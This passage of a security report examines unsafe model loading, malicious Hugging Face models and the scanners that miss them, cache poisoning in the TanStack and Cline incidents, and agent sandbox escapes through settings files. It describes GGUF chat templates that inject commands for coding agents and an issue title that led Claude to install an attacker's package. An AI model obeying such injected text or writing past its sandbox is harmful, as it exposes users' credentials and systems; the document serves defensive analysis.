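A restricted loader can have bugs of its own. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, describes one in PyTorch's weights-only loader. In PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, a malicious model file could run code even when the user had turned on weights-only loading. The entry rates the flaw as critical, at 9.3 out of 10. Version 2.6.0 fixes it and also makes weights-only loading the default, whereas users of earlier versions had to turn it on themselves.

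The flaw also affected software that relied on the loader. vLLM, a program for running language models on servers, had an earlier vulnerability in which loading a malicious model could run code on the server. Its developers responded by turning on weights-only loading, but according to Corgea's *CVE-2025-24357 Malicious model remote code execution fix bypass with PyTorch < 2.6.0*, this did not protect anyone using a PyTorch version before 2.6.0. Checking the setting alone is therefore not enough, because its protection depends on the library version and agents often install or downgrade libraries to get old code working.

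A second flaw followed in January 2026. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) describes a checkpoint file that could corrupt the program's memory while the weights-only loader read it, and potentially run code. It rates the flaw 8.8, and NixOS's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* gives 2.10.0 as the fixed version. A list of allowed functions offers little protection against such an error, because the damage comes from how the loader handles data and doesn't require a call to a forbidden function. The 84 malicious files could not have revealed the flaw, since they all worked by calling functions that a model has no reason to call.

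The loader is still useful despite these flaws. It blocked every malicious file in the test, most of which ordinary pickle loading would have run. But when a file comes from a stranger, it makes sense to also run the loader in a sandbox with no access to keys or personal files, and to pass on only the weights, in a data-only format.

### Agent frameworks that restore saved state

Agent frameworks also routinely save a task's progress so that it can resume after a crash or a pause for a person's approval. The saved state includes the conversation, the tool results and any other working data. LangGraph, one such framework, calls these saved states checkpoints, although they are unrelated to model weights. The program that resumes the task is the trusted reader if it has more access than the agent had.

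Before version 3.0 of the langgraph-checkpoint package, LangGraph's default tool for saving state fell back in some cases on an extended form of JSON that could also store custom Python objects. Loading state saved in this mode could run arbitrary Python code, a risk that plain JSON avoids (Docker Scout, *CVE-2025-64439*). To exploit this, an attacker first had to get the application to save harmful content in that mode. The fix prevents the loader from rebuilding custom objects saved that way. OSV's *GHSA-wwqv-p2pp-99h5* (2025) adds that the upgrade requires no changes to an application's own code. Deployments that use version 0.5 or later of the separate langgraph-api package are safe.

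In LangChain, a related framework, the mistake was in the saving step. LangChain labels its own objects in saved data so that the loader can distinguish them from ordinary content. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025), the saving functions failed to neutralise that label when it appeared in user-supplied data. When loading the data, LangChain treated it as one of its own objects. Versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 fix this. OSV's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025) rates the flaw 9.3, but its title gives the effect as extracting secrets, such as access keys, so the flaw should not be counted as a confirmed case of code execution.

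The LangChain flaw shows how someone can influence a saved file without having access to it. An agent's state contains what the agent has read, including web pages, documents and messages from strangers. If the framework saves that material and later wrongly loads part of it as an object, an attacker only needs to supply text. Restricting who can write to the file or requiring a signature would not have helped, because the application itself wrote the harmful content and would have signed it.

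## Malicious model files and the scanners that look for them

Most of the public evidence on harmful pickles concerns files that security companies and academics found on Hugging Face, where anyone can upload a model. Reports about these files often mix three kinds. Malware harms the person who loads it. Researchers' test files also run code when loaded, but only to demonstrate that this is possible, for instance by opening the calculator. The third kind, which includes most pickles, contains no unwanted code and is unsafe only because the format allows such code.

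### Cases from 2024 to 2026

JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* describes a PyTorch model that the security company found in 2024. Loading the model opened a reverse shell, in which the user's machine connects to a remote computer and accepts commands from it. JFrog suspected that researchers were responsible, because the remote address belonged to a South Korean research network and the page of a near-identical model told visitors not to download it. JFrog's staff connected a decoy machine to the attacker's server, but nobody sent a command before the connection ended a day later. Users also reported a related model as dangerous, and Hugging Face blocked it. JFrog assumed these users were victims, but they may have only inspected the file.

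JFrog counted about 100 models with payloads it called real and harmful. But it also says in the same article that most "malicious" payloads came from researchers and bug-bounty hunters trying to get code to run. The 100 models are better described as files that run unwanted code than as attacks.

On 20 January 2025, ReversingLabs, another security company, reported two models to Hugging Face, which removed them within 24 hours. ReversingLabs published its findings in February. The two repositories held four malicious files, which also opened a reverse shell. PyTorch's standard loading function could not open the models as uploaded, so a user would have had to load them another way. ReversingLabs thought the models looked like a test of a new method and named no victims. The case mattered mainly because Hugging Face's scanner had not flagged either model.

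The intent is clearer in Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned*, which the security company last updated in July 2026. One account had uploaded four model files. Rapid7 describes three of them, which on loading downloaded and started a remote-access trojan, a program that lets an outsider control the machine. None of the three was larger than 1.6 kilobytes, far too small for a useful model. Hugging Face already showed a warning about the files, and Rapid7 names no victims.

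*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) gives the fullest data for 2026. Ali and Case scanned 145,000 models uploaded to three platforms between 25 March and 5 May and found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face. They class only two as real malware. The first posed as a version of the language model Qwen2 and opened a reverse shell. Its weights should have taken up about 300 megabytes, but the file had only 10 kilobytes. Hugging Face's scanners missed it for three days, and it was downloaded 108 times in that period. The second collected details about the machine and its user accounts and sent them to outside servers. Hugging Face had flagged that one, and nobody had downloaded it.

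Of the other 39 models, 31 have names that identify them as scanner bypasses or proofs of concept. One of these 31 was the most downloaded of all 41 models, with 192 downloads, so download counts are a poor measure of the number of victims.

Ali and Case kept scanning until 19 August and found two more pieces of real malware. One, disguised as a small text model, had 126 downloads within an hour of its upload. The other, disguised as a Llama model, read the user's command history and opened a reverse shell. Hugging Face disabled access to it after Ali and Case reported it.

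Later cases involved other methods and motives. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) describes a wave of fake Qwen2 models that mined cryptocurrency at the user's expense. One of the most popular fakes contained no neural network.

*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes five malicious models in GGUF, a common format for running language models on one's own computer. The attackers altered the chat template, a short script that arranges the conversation before the model reads it, so that it added instructions the user never saw. The files are not pickles, and loading them does not start the attacker's program. Two models gave the user a command to run that would start a trojan stored in the file. The other three gave coding agents with shell access instructions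 to download and run a script.

The "victims" in Düzgün's title are 2,428 downloads, and Düzgün notes that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. The three models aimed at agents account for 482 of those downloads, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026). The two models with the trojan account for the rest. Their uploader added the hidden instruction only on 26 November, a day before the count, so copies downloaded earlier contained the trojan but nothing to start it.

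### What the platform-wide counts measure

Several teams have run large scans of Hugging Face. Ali and Case cite MalHug, an academic scanner that looks for suspicious code in model files and in scripts that load datasets. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a JFrog count several times larger than JFrog's 2024 figure.

| Scan | Examined | What it counted | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
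| MalHug | Over 705,000 models | Models judged malicious from their code | 91 |
| JFrog, cited by Trend Micro | Over 1 million models | Models containing malicious code | 400 |
| Ali and Case, uploads of March to May 2026 | 145,000 models on three platforms | Models that acted harmfully when loaded or used | 41 |
| Ali and Case, until August 2026 | 224,164 models | The same | 105 |
| Düzgün, November 2026 | 3,273,389 repositories | Malicious GGUF models | 5 |

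These numbers don't form a trend. Düzgün examined the most repositories but found the fewest cases because the search covered only one format. The totals from Ali and Case include researchers' test files. They found four cases of real malware among about 329,000 Hugging Face models, or roughly one in 82,000. That rate is a minimum because their method misses some files.

Files that are unsafe only in format are vastly more common, since nearly half of the popular repositories contain pickles.

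### How a scanner judges a file

Most scanners list a pickle's instructions without running them, as Python's *pickletools* does, and check the functions named in them against a list of dangerous ones. Hugging Face scans every upload with PickleScan, an open-source scanner of this kind, and with scanners from Protect AI and JFrog. In 2024, JFrog reported that Hugging Face marked suspicious files as unsafe but still let people download them.

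A scanner that relies on such a list misses dangerous functions that aren't on it and can flag harmless uses of functions that are. For example, one listed function reads an object's attribute by name. An attacker could misuse it, but Ohayon and colleagues point out that it also appears in the training settings that Hugging Face's library saves with an adapted model, so the scanner can flag a harmless file.

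False alarms far outnumber real finds. Ohayon and colleagues report that about 98% of flags on Hugging Face are wrong. Ali and Case ran four scanners on 10,000 models, checked all 565 flagged models by hand and confirmed only eight as malicious. A fairly low error rate can produce such a ratio when few models are malicious. In a separate test, PickleScan wrongly flagged 16 of 252 harmless models, or 6.3%. At that rate, 10,000 harmless models would produce about 630 false alarms, making the few malicious models hard to find.

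Ali and Case built ModelShield to judge files by what they do. It loads and uses each model in a separate process and records the process's requests to the operating system. It then looks for harmful sequences, such as reading a login key and sending a similar amount of data to another computer. The researchers compared it with existing scanners on the models that Kellas and colleagues had used to test PickleBall:

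| Tool | Malicious models flagged (of 84) | Harmless models flagged (of 252) |
|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 79 | 16 |
| ModelScan | 75 | 16 |
| ModelAudit | 82 | 91 |
| ModelShield | 47 | 0 |

ModelShield missed 37 of the 84 models, but 23 of those ran without doing any harm (16 only printed text), and one had no payload. The other 13 were broken or needed Windows or software that the test machine lacked. The 23 demonstrations and the one mislabelled model make up more than a quarter of this standard collection of malicious models.

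Running the file still doesn't replace reading it. A test run can miss malware that activates only on a certain date or input, and a tool that runs on Linux misses malware written for Windows. ModelShield typically takes 12.3 seconds per model, whereas PickleScan takes less than a tenth of a second. Ali and Case recommend using both approaches.

### Why a scanner and a loader can disagree

A scanner protects a user only if it reads a file the same way the loader will. The two are separate programs, often written by different developers, and even a small difference in how they read a file can let malicious code through.

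The models that ReversingLabs found were damaged pickles. At that time, PickleScan checked whether a pickle was valid before looking for dangerous functions, and if the check failed, it reported an error and skipped the search. Python's loader does not validate the file first, so it runs everything before the damaged part and stops only when it reaches the damage. Hugging Face has since changed PickleScan to detect threats in damaged files.

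JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) describes three more flaws in PickleScan, each rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity. Two made the scanner fail on files that PyTorch would still load. The third made it rate a dangerous function as only suspicious. JFrog reported all three on 29 June 2025, the developers fixed them in version 0.0.31 on 2 September, and JFrog published the details on 2 December. JFrog sells its own scanning service, so it has a commercial interest in showing the weaknesses of a free one. Its advice is still sound. It recommends treating a model as unsafe and removing it if a scan fails for any reason, which also protects against similar flaws that nobody has found yet.

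*The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2026), presented at USENIX Security, is the broadest study of these gaps. The team identified 22 ways that five major AI frameworks load pickles, and existing scanners missed 19 entirely. They also found 133 functions that an attacker could misuse, and even the best scanner missed 89% of these. The team reported its findings to the affected vendors and received a $12,000 bounty.

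Those percentages describe what a skilled attacker could get past the scanners, and most of the malware on Hugging Face may be cruder. But Ali and Case believe that the fake Qwen2 model from March 2026 was the first real attack to use one of the loading methods in the study. In their own test of ten loading methods, the best of the four conventional scanners detected five of them.

### A scanner that learns from examples

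Ohayon and colleagues tried to do without lists of functions. Their scanner, SafePickle, uses only how often each type of instruction occurs in a file. For each type i, it records the share f<sub>i</sub> = n<sub>i</sub>/N, where n<sub>i</sub> is the number of instructions of that type and N is the total number of instructions. The pickle for the pair (1, 2) has six instructions. Two of them put a small number on the stack, so that type has a share of 2/6, and the other four types have 1/6 each. A classifier then learns which combinations of shares are typical of malicious files.

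The method takes under a thousandth of a second per file. But it ignores which function a file calls, so it cannot distinguish a harmful file from a harmless one with the same mixture. The researchers leave attacks that deliberately alter the mixture to future work.

The researchers collected 727 files from Hugging Face, translated each pickle into readable Python code, and labelled 648 files as harmless and 79 as malicious. The best classifier was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. On files held back from training, it caught 87.5% of the malicious ones and passed 96.9% of the harmless ones.

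The paper summarises its results with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged files that are malicious with the share of malicious files that are flagged. It reports 90% for SafePickle and between 7% and 63% for existing scanners. These scores are not quite comparable, because SafePickle's 90% matches an average of two scores, one for malicious files and one for harmless files, while PickleScan's score covers malicious files alone. SafePickle's two rates fit a test set of 16 malicious and 130 harmless files, which would give it an F1 score of 82% for malicious files alone. SafePickle still leads on this dataset, but by a smaller margin.

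SafePickle did worse on unfamiliar files. When the researchers trained it on their own collection and tested it on PickleBall's, it caught 93% of the malicious files but wrongly flagged about 39% of the harmless ones. The abstract reports that it beat PickleBall in this test, with an F1 score of 81.22% to PickleBall's 76.09%. However, the paper's table shows PickleBall doing better on both kinds of file: it blocked every malicious one and wrongly rejected only about 20% of the harmless ones. PickleBall's F1 score can't be the lower one if both were calculated on the same files with the same formula. PickleScan also did better than SafePickle on both kinds of file, but the abstract omits its F1 score of 86.79%.

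PickleScan's results depend heavily on the collection too. It flagged every harmless file in SafePickle's dataset but only about 7% of those in PickleBall's.

SafePickle detected all nine files that the team rebuilt from the study by Liu and colleagues, and all five samples of working malware, including the four ReversingLabs files. It could be useful as a second check when conventional scanners fail to open a file, but it raised so many false alarms on new data that it would be hard to use alone.

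### When an agent fetches the model

In most of these cases, a person uploaded a harmful file for others to download. The cases show that loading a stranger's model can run that stranger's code, but not how often agents write such files during normal work.

ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes JFrog's discovery of an agent that published a fake Llama model designed to steal login details. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran on the agent's own machine and exposed the agent's access key and database password. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no outside victims. The attack used Python files supplied with the model, not a pickle. The campaign's aim was malware, so the case doesn't show that an agent fitting a model to sales figures is likely to leave a harmful file behind.

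Agents are more closely linked to malicious model files through downloading. Ohayon and colleagues note that some software fetches a model without telling the user, and an agent may do the same when a task calls for one. It might well search for a familiar name, and the real malware of 2026 used names such as Qwen2, Llama and MiniLM. Hugging Face puts its warning on the model's web page, so an agent that fetches the model by name in a script may not see it. The scans can't show how often agents download malicious models, because download counts don't distinguish agents from people.

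A sandbox that blocks the network would keep a reverse shell from connecting when the agent loads a malicious model file. But the agent may leave the file in the workspace with a script that loads it, and the sandbox doesn't protect the user who runs that script on the host.

The three GGUF models aimed at coding agents do their harm after loading, so a safer loader would not stop them. The altered template in the model file acts as a prompt injection, and the model then outputs the download command as it would any other command. Whether that command runs depends on the harness's permissions and the sandbox.

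## Caches that carry content into a more trusted process

A user who downloads a model at least knows that the file came from somewhere else, but nothing about a cached file shows this. A cache stores things that a program has already downloaded or computed so that it can reuse them. Each entry has a key, a label made from whatever the program was looking for, such as the name and version of a library. The program uses the entry under that key if there is one, and otherwise downloads or computes the result and saves it.

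Hardly anyone reviews cache entries. People think of a cache as disposable because deleting it only means waiting for it to be rebuilt. Most projects also configure version control to ignore it, so changes don't appear in the list of edits that a user checks. Programs reuse the entries automatically. Entries can also be very large, and one that an attacker altered in May 2026 took up 1.1 gigabytes.

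A cache key identifies what a program asked for, but in many caches nothing checks that the content stored under the key is correct. Someone who can write to the cache can put altered content under a correct key, and a process with more access may later load it. Security researchers call this cache poisoning.

### Package and build caches

Package managers cache the libraries they download, and build tools cache the parts of a program they have already built. On a user's own computer, any unrestricted process under the user's account can usually write to these caches, and later installs and builds read from them. If a sandbox lets the agent write to the shared package cache so that installs work, it also gives the agent a way to affect the user's other projects that use that cache.

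Software teams also build and test their code on rented machines. GitHub's service for this, GitHub Actions, normally starts each job on a fresh virtual machine so nothing from one job can affect another. But downloading the same libraries every time is slow, so many jobs restore them from a cache at the start and save them again at the end. The cache can therefore carry files from one job to another, even though their machines otherwise share nothing.

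A cache key usually includes a hash (a short code computed from a file's content) of the lockfile, which lists the exact version of every library in the project. The release job for the coding agent Cline used this kind of key. As *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) shows, Cline's developers had noted that the job should reuse stored libraries only if the lockfile matched exactly. But the hash covers only the list of libraries, so a match does not verify the stored libraries themselves.

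Many lockfiles record a hash of each package's content, and the package manager checks what it downloads against that hash. This check happens in the job that first fills a folder of installed libraries, and a later job that restores the folder from a cache doesn't repeat it.

### Compiled Python code

When a program imports a source file, Python translates the file into bytecode, a compact form that the interpreter can run, and saves the bytecode in a folder beside the source. The first Python process to import the file writes the bytecode, and that process may be the agent running tests in its sandbox. The next process to import the file, such as one the user starts in a terminal, reads the saved bytecode. Both processes usually work in the same project folder, so the sandbox allows the write.

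By default, the compiled file records the source file's size and modification time, and Python compares both with the source before it uses the bytecode. A project can have Python compare a hash of the source instead. In either case, Python does not check that the bytecode is what the source would produce. If a compromised library altered the bytecode during the agent's test run, the user could review all of the source and still run the altered code.

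### Saved function results

Data analysis often repeats slow calculations, so some libraries, including joblib, can save a function's results on disk. Joblib saves them with pickle. The first script to call the function writes the result, and any later script that calls it with the same inputs reads that result back. Joblib looks up the result by a key that identifies the function and includes a hash of the inputs, and it also checks whether the function's code has changed.

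None of this covers the stored pickle, so an altered entry can run code in the script that loads it. A user who would never knowingly open an untrusted pickle may load many this way without noticing, because the script contains only an ordinary function call.

### The TanStack compromise

TanStack is an open-source project that makes JavaScript libraries for building websites. On 11 May 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 of its packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. The attack depended on a cache that no AI agent had written, but an agent in a low-trust job could have written to the same cache. The project published an unusually detailed account of the attack.

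According to TanStack's *Postmortem*, the attacker submitted a pull request, a proposed change to the code. An automated job built the attacker's version to measure how the change would affect the size of the software. The developers knew this was risky, so they had given the job read-only permissions and moved the step that posts the results into a separate job.

The precaution failed for two reasons. GitHub's job permissions did not govern the cache, which had its own credential. The event that triggered the job also made it run as part of the main repository, so it shared a cache with the release job.

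The build ran the attacker's code, which placed altered files among the stored libraries. At 11:29 UTC, GitHub's caching tool saved them under the key that the release job would later look for. Two minutes later, the attacker replaced the proposed change with a copy of the current code, so that it appeared to change nothing, and then closed it, which left the cache entry in place.

Almost eight hours later, a maintainer accepted an unrelated change from someone else, which started the release job at 19:15. The job ran on a fresh machine, but that gave no protection because the job copied the altered files onto it. Programs among those files took a short-lived publishing credential from the machine's memory and used it to publish directly to npm. The first malicious versions appeared at 19:20:39. A second release run restored the same cache, and its malicious versions appeared at 19:26:14.

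The project's own publishing step never produced these packages. In the first run, GitHub skipped that step because the tests had failed. TanStack considers this lucky, since the malware had broken the tests and made the attack easier to notice. An outside researcher reported the packages at about 19:50.

TanStack published its account the same day and listed questions it had not yet answered, including whether the size-measuring job had really called the caching tool. *Cache Poisoning Through pull_request_target*, by the security company SafeDep, helps answer that question because it identifies a caching step in the setup code that the job used. SafeDep also counted at least eight code pushes over about 12 hours, which gave the attacker several chances to get the cache right. The two accounts differ on how the attacker then published. SafeDep believes the attacker used a stolen GitHub token,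 but TanStack's version is more convincing because it matches the publishing records to the two release runs.

The malicious commit listed "claude" as its author. TanStack found that the attacker had made up this identity and that it did not belong to Anthropic's model. SafeDep thinks the name could be misdirection or a sign that the attacker used AI tools. Even if the attacker did use AI tools, the build of a stranger's pull request filled the cache, and no agent was working for the project.

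Anyone who installed an affected version ran malware that collected cloud, GitHub and SSH credentials and tried to republish itself in other packages the victim maintained. GitLab's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026) rates the incident 9.6 out of 10 for severity. NVD's entry of the same name (2026) classes it as embedded malicious code, which describes the packages but not the cache behind them. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added it to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 27 May, according to CIRCL's entry (2026). Grafana Labs, one of the software makers the attack reached, describes the consequences in *Post incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident*.

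### The Cline incident

At Cline, strangers could reach the shared cache by writing to an AI agent. On 21 December 2025, the company added a job in which Claude read and responded to each new issue (a public bug report or question). Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) explains that any GitHub user could start this job by opening an issue, and that Claude could run shell commands in it. The job had permission only to read the repository and write to issues, but it shared a cache with the nightly release job, which held the credentials for publishing Cline's software.

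Khan, a security researcher, tested the first step on a copy of the repository. He put instructions in an issue title, and Claude installed a package he chose every time, so a stranger's text could run code in the job. Khan then described how that code could poison the release job's cache and obtain the credentials. He had used the caching technique in other projects, but according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, he did not openly test on Cline's own repository.

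The second step is harder while the genuine libraries are still cached, because a job cannot overwrite an existing entry in GitHub's cache. But GitHub deletes the least recently used entries when a repository's caches exceed 10 gigabytes, which frees their keys. Until November 2025 it did this only once every 24 hours. Since then it has done so immediately, which Khan says made poisoning much easier.

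Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026 and received no answer until he published it on 9 February. Cline removed the job within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. On 17 February, someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The release added only a step that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent that users had not asked for. Likhith (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads in the roughly eight hours before Cline withdrew it.

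It is established that an agent followed injected instructions on a copy of the repository and that someone misused a real token, but the evidence connecting the two is circumstantial. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) recovered an issue containing injected instructions, which an unknown account had opened on Cline's real repository on 28 January. Khan found that several nightly release runs between 31 January and 3 February had failed in a rare way that his own cache-poisoning demonstration tool can cause. On 10 February, an anonymous person wrote to him claiming to hold valid Cline credentials.

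The issue shows that someone attempted the injection, but the cache and token steps are inferred. The attacker had deleted the scripts that would show what ran next, and Bargury could not recover the ones used against Cline. Bargury still presents the whole chain as established, and thinks the attacker was probably a bug-bounty hunter who had found Khan's public test copy. Cline says an attacker could have used the cache route, and SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* noted that nobody had publicly confirmed how the token was stolen. A poisoned cache is the most likely explanation, but the incident is not a proven case of an agent writing one.

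### What one run leaves for the next

Caches left by one run of an agent can also disrupt a later run in the same folder, even without an attack. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reviewed 164 scholarly works and 100 practitioner records and concluded that many apparent model failures originate elsewhere in the system. Leftover files can cause such failures.

Suppose an agent adds up a user's sales figures with a function that takes the name of a data file, and joblib caches the result. A week later, the user replaces the file with new figures under the same name. When a second agent calls the function, joblib returns last week's totals because the file name has not changed. No error appears, so the agent reports the old totals as current.

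Installed libraries can mislead an agent in a similar way. Suppose one agent installs a library that its code needs but doesn't add it to the project's dependency list. A second agent's tests pass because the library is still installed, but the program then fails on a colleague's machine, which lacks it.

Compiled Python code can also go stale, although this is rarer. By default, Python checks whether the source file's size or modification time has changed, but it records the time only to the second. If a script changes a tax rate in the file from 19 to 21 and runs the program again within the same second, the size and recorded time may both be unchanged, in which case Python uses the old bytecode.

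The consequences are more serious when a later run has more access than an earlier one. An agent might try out unfamiliar packages in a sandbox during one run, then use the user's login keys to update their website from the same folder in a later run. Code that a malicious package hid in a cache during the first run could then take effect in the second.

### Separating caches by trust

The most direct defence is to stop less trusted processes from writing to a cache that more trusted ones read. GitHub made this the default for some jobs on 26 June 2026. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) explains that a job now has read-only access to the main branch's cache if it runs in that branch's context and an outsider can trigger it. The jobs that TanStack and Cline used meet that description. A job that loses write access still runs, but it logs a warning and saves nothing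 to the cache.

The rule depends on who can start a job, but an agent can also read hostile text in a job that a trusted event starts. If Cline's agent had read the day's issues on a nightly schedule, GitHub would have let the job write to the cache, because scheduled jobs count as trusted and keep full access. A compromised library could also write to the cache during a build that starts when a maintainer accepts a change.

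A separate proposal from GitHub would cover those cases by letting a project set each job's cache access to `write`, `read` or `none`. It recommends `none` for jobs that run AI agents. The cache service would enforce the setting, so no program inside the job could get around it. But the default is `write`, so a project would be protected only if it knew to change the setting.

GitHub has also made it harder for attackers to reach the cache. Since 18 June 2026, the new version of its tool for fetching a project's code has refused by default to fetch an outsider's proposed code into certain privileged jobs (GitHub, 2026). This would have blocked TanStack's size-measuring job. GitHub later extended the refusal to older versions, but projects that had fixed an exact version, as TanStack had, need to upgrade to get it. The change would not have helped Cline, where the outsider supplied only text.

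### Release jobs, hashes and fresh environments

A release job needs a stricter rule because it can be compromised by what it reads from a shared cache. Read-only access would therefore not have helped TanStack. Khan advises against using caches at all in jobs that hold publishing credentials, since the integrity of the release matters more than a few minutes of build time. Cline removed caching from such jobs after Khan's disclosure.

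TanStack reached the same point in three steps, according to SafeDep's reconstruction from the project's records. It first changed the trigger that had let outsiders' code into the shared cache, then changed the key so that no job would find the old entries. By the next morning, it had switched off caching in the shared setup. Changing only the key would have discarded the poisoned entry but left the attacker free to write another. Masiero (2026) reports in *After cyberattacks* that TanStack planned to bring back caching, but only to restore entries, not save new ones.

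Content hashes let a trusted process reuse files that a less trusted one has handled, as long as the less trusted process can't change the expected hashes. For downloaded packages, these hashes can come from a lockfile that a person has reviewed, if the package manager checks the stored copies again before using them. A hash stored in the cache beside the file is not enough, because an attacker who can replace the file can also replace the hash. Hashes are less useful for build results, because nobody knows the correct hash of a new program until a trusted machine has built it.

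On a user's own computer, the simplest protection is to give each agent task its own copy of the project and its own package cache, and to delete both afterwards. This also prevents the accidental errors, but it means repeated downloads and slower first runs. If the user and the agent have to share a folder, they can still separate some caches. Python can store compiled files in a different place, so the user's programs don't have to load bytecode from the agent's sandbox. The user can keep saved function results in a folder that only they can write to, or store them in a data-only format such as JSON.

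## Configuration files that name commands

JSON is safer than pickle because loading it can't call a function. But the program that loads a JSON file may then run text from it as a command. For example, Claude Code keeps its settings in JSON, and some of those settings are commands. The risk also depends on what the program does with a file's contents, so the format alone doesn't show whether the file is harmless.

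### Why settings contain commands

Many settings, such as the text size in an editor, only adjust a program, but others determine which commands it runs. Teams build and test their software in different ways, so an editor lets each project supply its own commands. Teams usually keep these settings in the project folder so that everyone with a copy of the project has the same set-up.

A setting that contains no command can also control which programs run. In Claude Code, a project's settings can define environment variables, which are named values that a program passes to the programs it starts. One of them is the search path, which lists the directories where the system looks for programs. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) reports a test in which a project changed that path, and Claude Code then ran a program from the project instead of Git. The user had trusted the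 project but had not yet typed a prompt. Datadog argues that no list of dangerous variables can be complete, because any program can treat a variable as an instruction.

### Readers and triggers

Six kinds of file on a developer's machine commonly work this way:

| File | Trusted reader | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Shell start-up file | The shell | Logging in or opening a terminal |
| Editor task | The editor | Opening the folder, or starting the task by hand |
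| Agent hook | The harness | A set event, such as the start of a session or the end of a turn |
| Tool-server definition | The harness | Opening a trusted project |
| Git setting or Git hook | Git, often started by an editor or a harness | A check for changed files, or a commit |
| Python environment | The editor's Python extension | The extension's search for a copy of Python |

A sandbox should keep the agent out of the shell start-up file, but the file is still an attractive target. CraftedSignal (2026) describes an attack that exploits CVE-2026-55607, a flaw in Claude Code's sandbox, to overwrite a start-up file. The other five kinds of file are often inside the workspace, where the agent normally has permission to write.

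An editor task is a saved command for a job such as building or testing the project. Most tasks run only when the user starts them, but a project's settings can make a task run when someone opens the folder. An agent hook is also a saved command, but the harness runs it. Teams use hooks to automate routine steps, such as formatting the code each time the agent finishes a turn (its work on one request).

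A tool-server definition describes an MCP server. The harness only connects to a remote server, but it has to start a local one, so a local server's definition names the program to run. In Datadog's test, Codex started a server defined by a trusted project as soon as the project opened, even though the model had not asked for any of the server's tools.

Git settings can name helper programs, and Git hooks are scripts that run at events such as commits. Cloning a repository, the usual way to copy one, leaves out its local settings and hooks, so a stranger can't easily supply them. An agent working in the clone can still add them.

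A Python environment is a folder with its own copy of Python and the libraries a project needs. It has the same effect as a settings file. If an agent has replaced the copy of Python inside, the editor's extension may run the replacement while trying to identify it.

### A settings file that did not exist yet

In CVE-2026-25725, the trusted program that read the configuration file was the harness itself. OSV's *GHSA-ff64-7w26-62rf* (2026) describes a flaw in the sandbox that Claude Code sets up with bubblewrap, a Linux tool that gives a process a restricted view of the filesystem.

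Claude Code can read two settings files from a project's `.claude` folder: `settings.json`, which a team shares, and `settings.local.json`, which holds one person's preferences. The sandbox left the folder writable but made the personal file read-only. It did not protect the shared file if that file was missing when Claude Code started. Malicious code in the sandbox could create the file and add hooks, including ones that run at the start of a session. When the user next started Claude Code, it ran those hooks on the host with the user's privileges.

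The advisory refers to malicious code in the sandbox, so the attack did not depend on misleading the model. A compromised library could have created the file during an ordinary build, and the hooks would have run only after a restart.

An outside researcher reported the flaw, and Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.2. All earlier versions are affected. Users with automatic updates received the fix automatically. OSV's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026) gives 6 February 2026 as the publication date.

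Tenable's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026) lists a severity of 10 out of 10 under version 3 of the scoring system and 7.7 under version 4. Only the version 4 rating reflects that the attack needs certain conditions and some involvement by the user. The lower score fits the advisory better, because the attack works only if the file is missing and someone restarts the program.

This kind of gap is easy to overlook, because a tester who tried the sandbox in a project that already had the shared file would have found it protected. But most projects have only a few of the optional settings files that their tools accept, so a sandbox has to protect the path where a tool will look for a settings file, even if the file doesn't exist yet.

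A harness can stop an agent from creating a settings file by putting an empty, read-only file with the same name there before the session. This leaves unused files in many projects, and the harness's makers have to know every name in advance. Making the whole settings folder read-only also covers names they didn't anticipate, but it blocks legitimate work there, such as writing a custom command that the user asked for. A harness could instead compare the settings with those from before the session and ask the user about any change before acting on it. This allows useful edits but relies on the user to recognise a bad one.

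### Pillar's seven findings

In July 2026, Pillar published the details of its seven findings in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity, Google's agent-based code editor. Cohen and colleagues sort them into four failure modes:

| Product | What carried the action outside the sandbox | Failure mode | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Hook settings | Settings that are code | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
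| Cursor | Git settings | Settings that are code | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | Python environment | Settings that are code | Fixed |
| Antigravity | Editor task | Settings that are code | Accepted as valid, rating lowered |
| Antigravity | macOS features left available | Incomplete list of prohibitions | Accepted as valid, rating lowered |
| Codex | A Git command approved in advance | Command judged safe by its name | Fixed in 0.95.0, bounty paid |
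| Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI | Docker Desktop | Privileged service outside the sandbox | Cursor fixed it; the other two did not treat it as a flaw to fix |

Four of the seven findings involve the settings and environments described above. The other three need different remedies. Antigravity's sandbox on macOS allowed everything its rules did not forbid, so its makers had to anticipate every dangerous feature of the operating system. Codex let a Git command run without approval because the command normally only displays information, but some uses of it have other effects. The Cursor user whose agent changed the zsh start-up file had a similar problem with a command that prints text.

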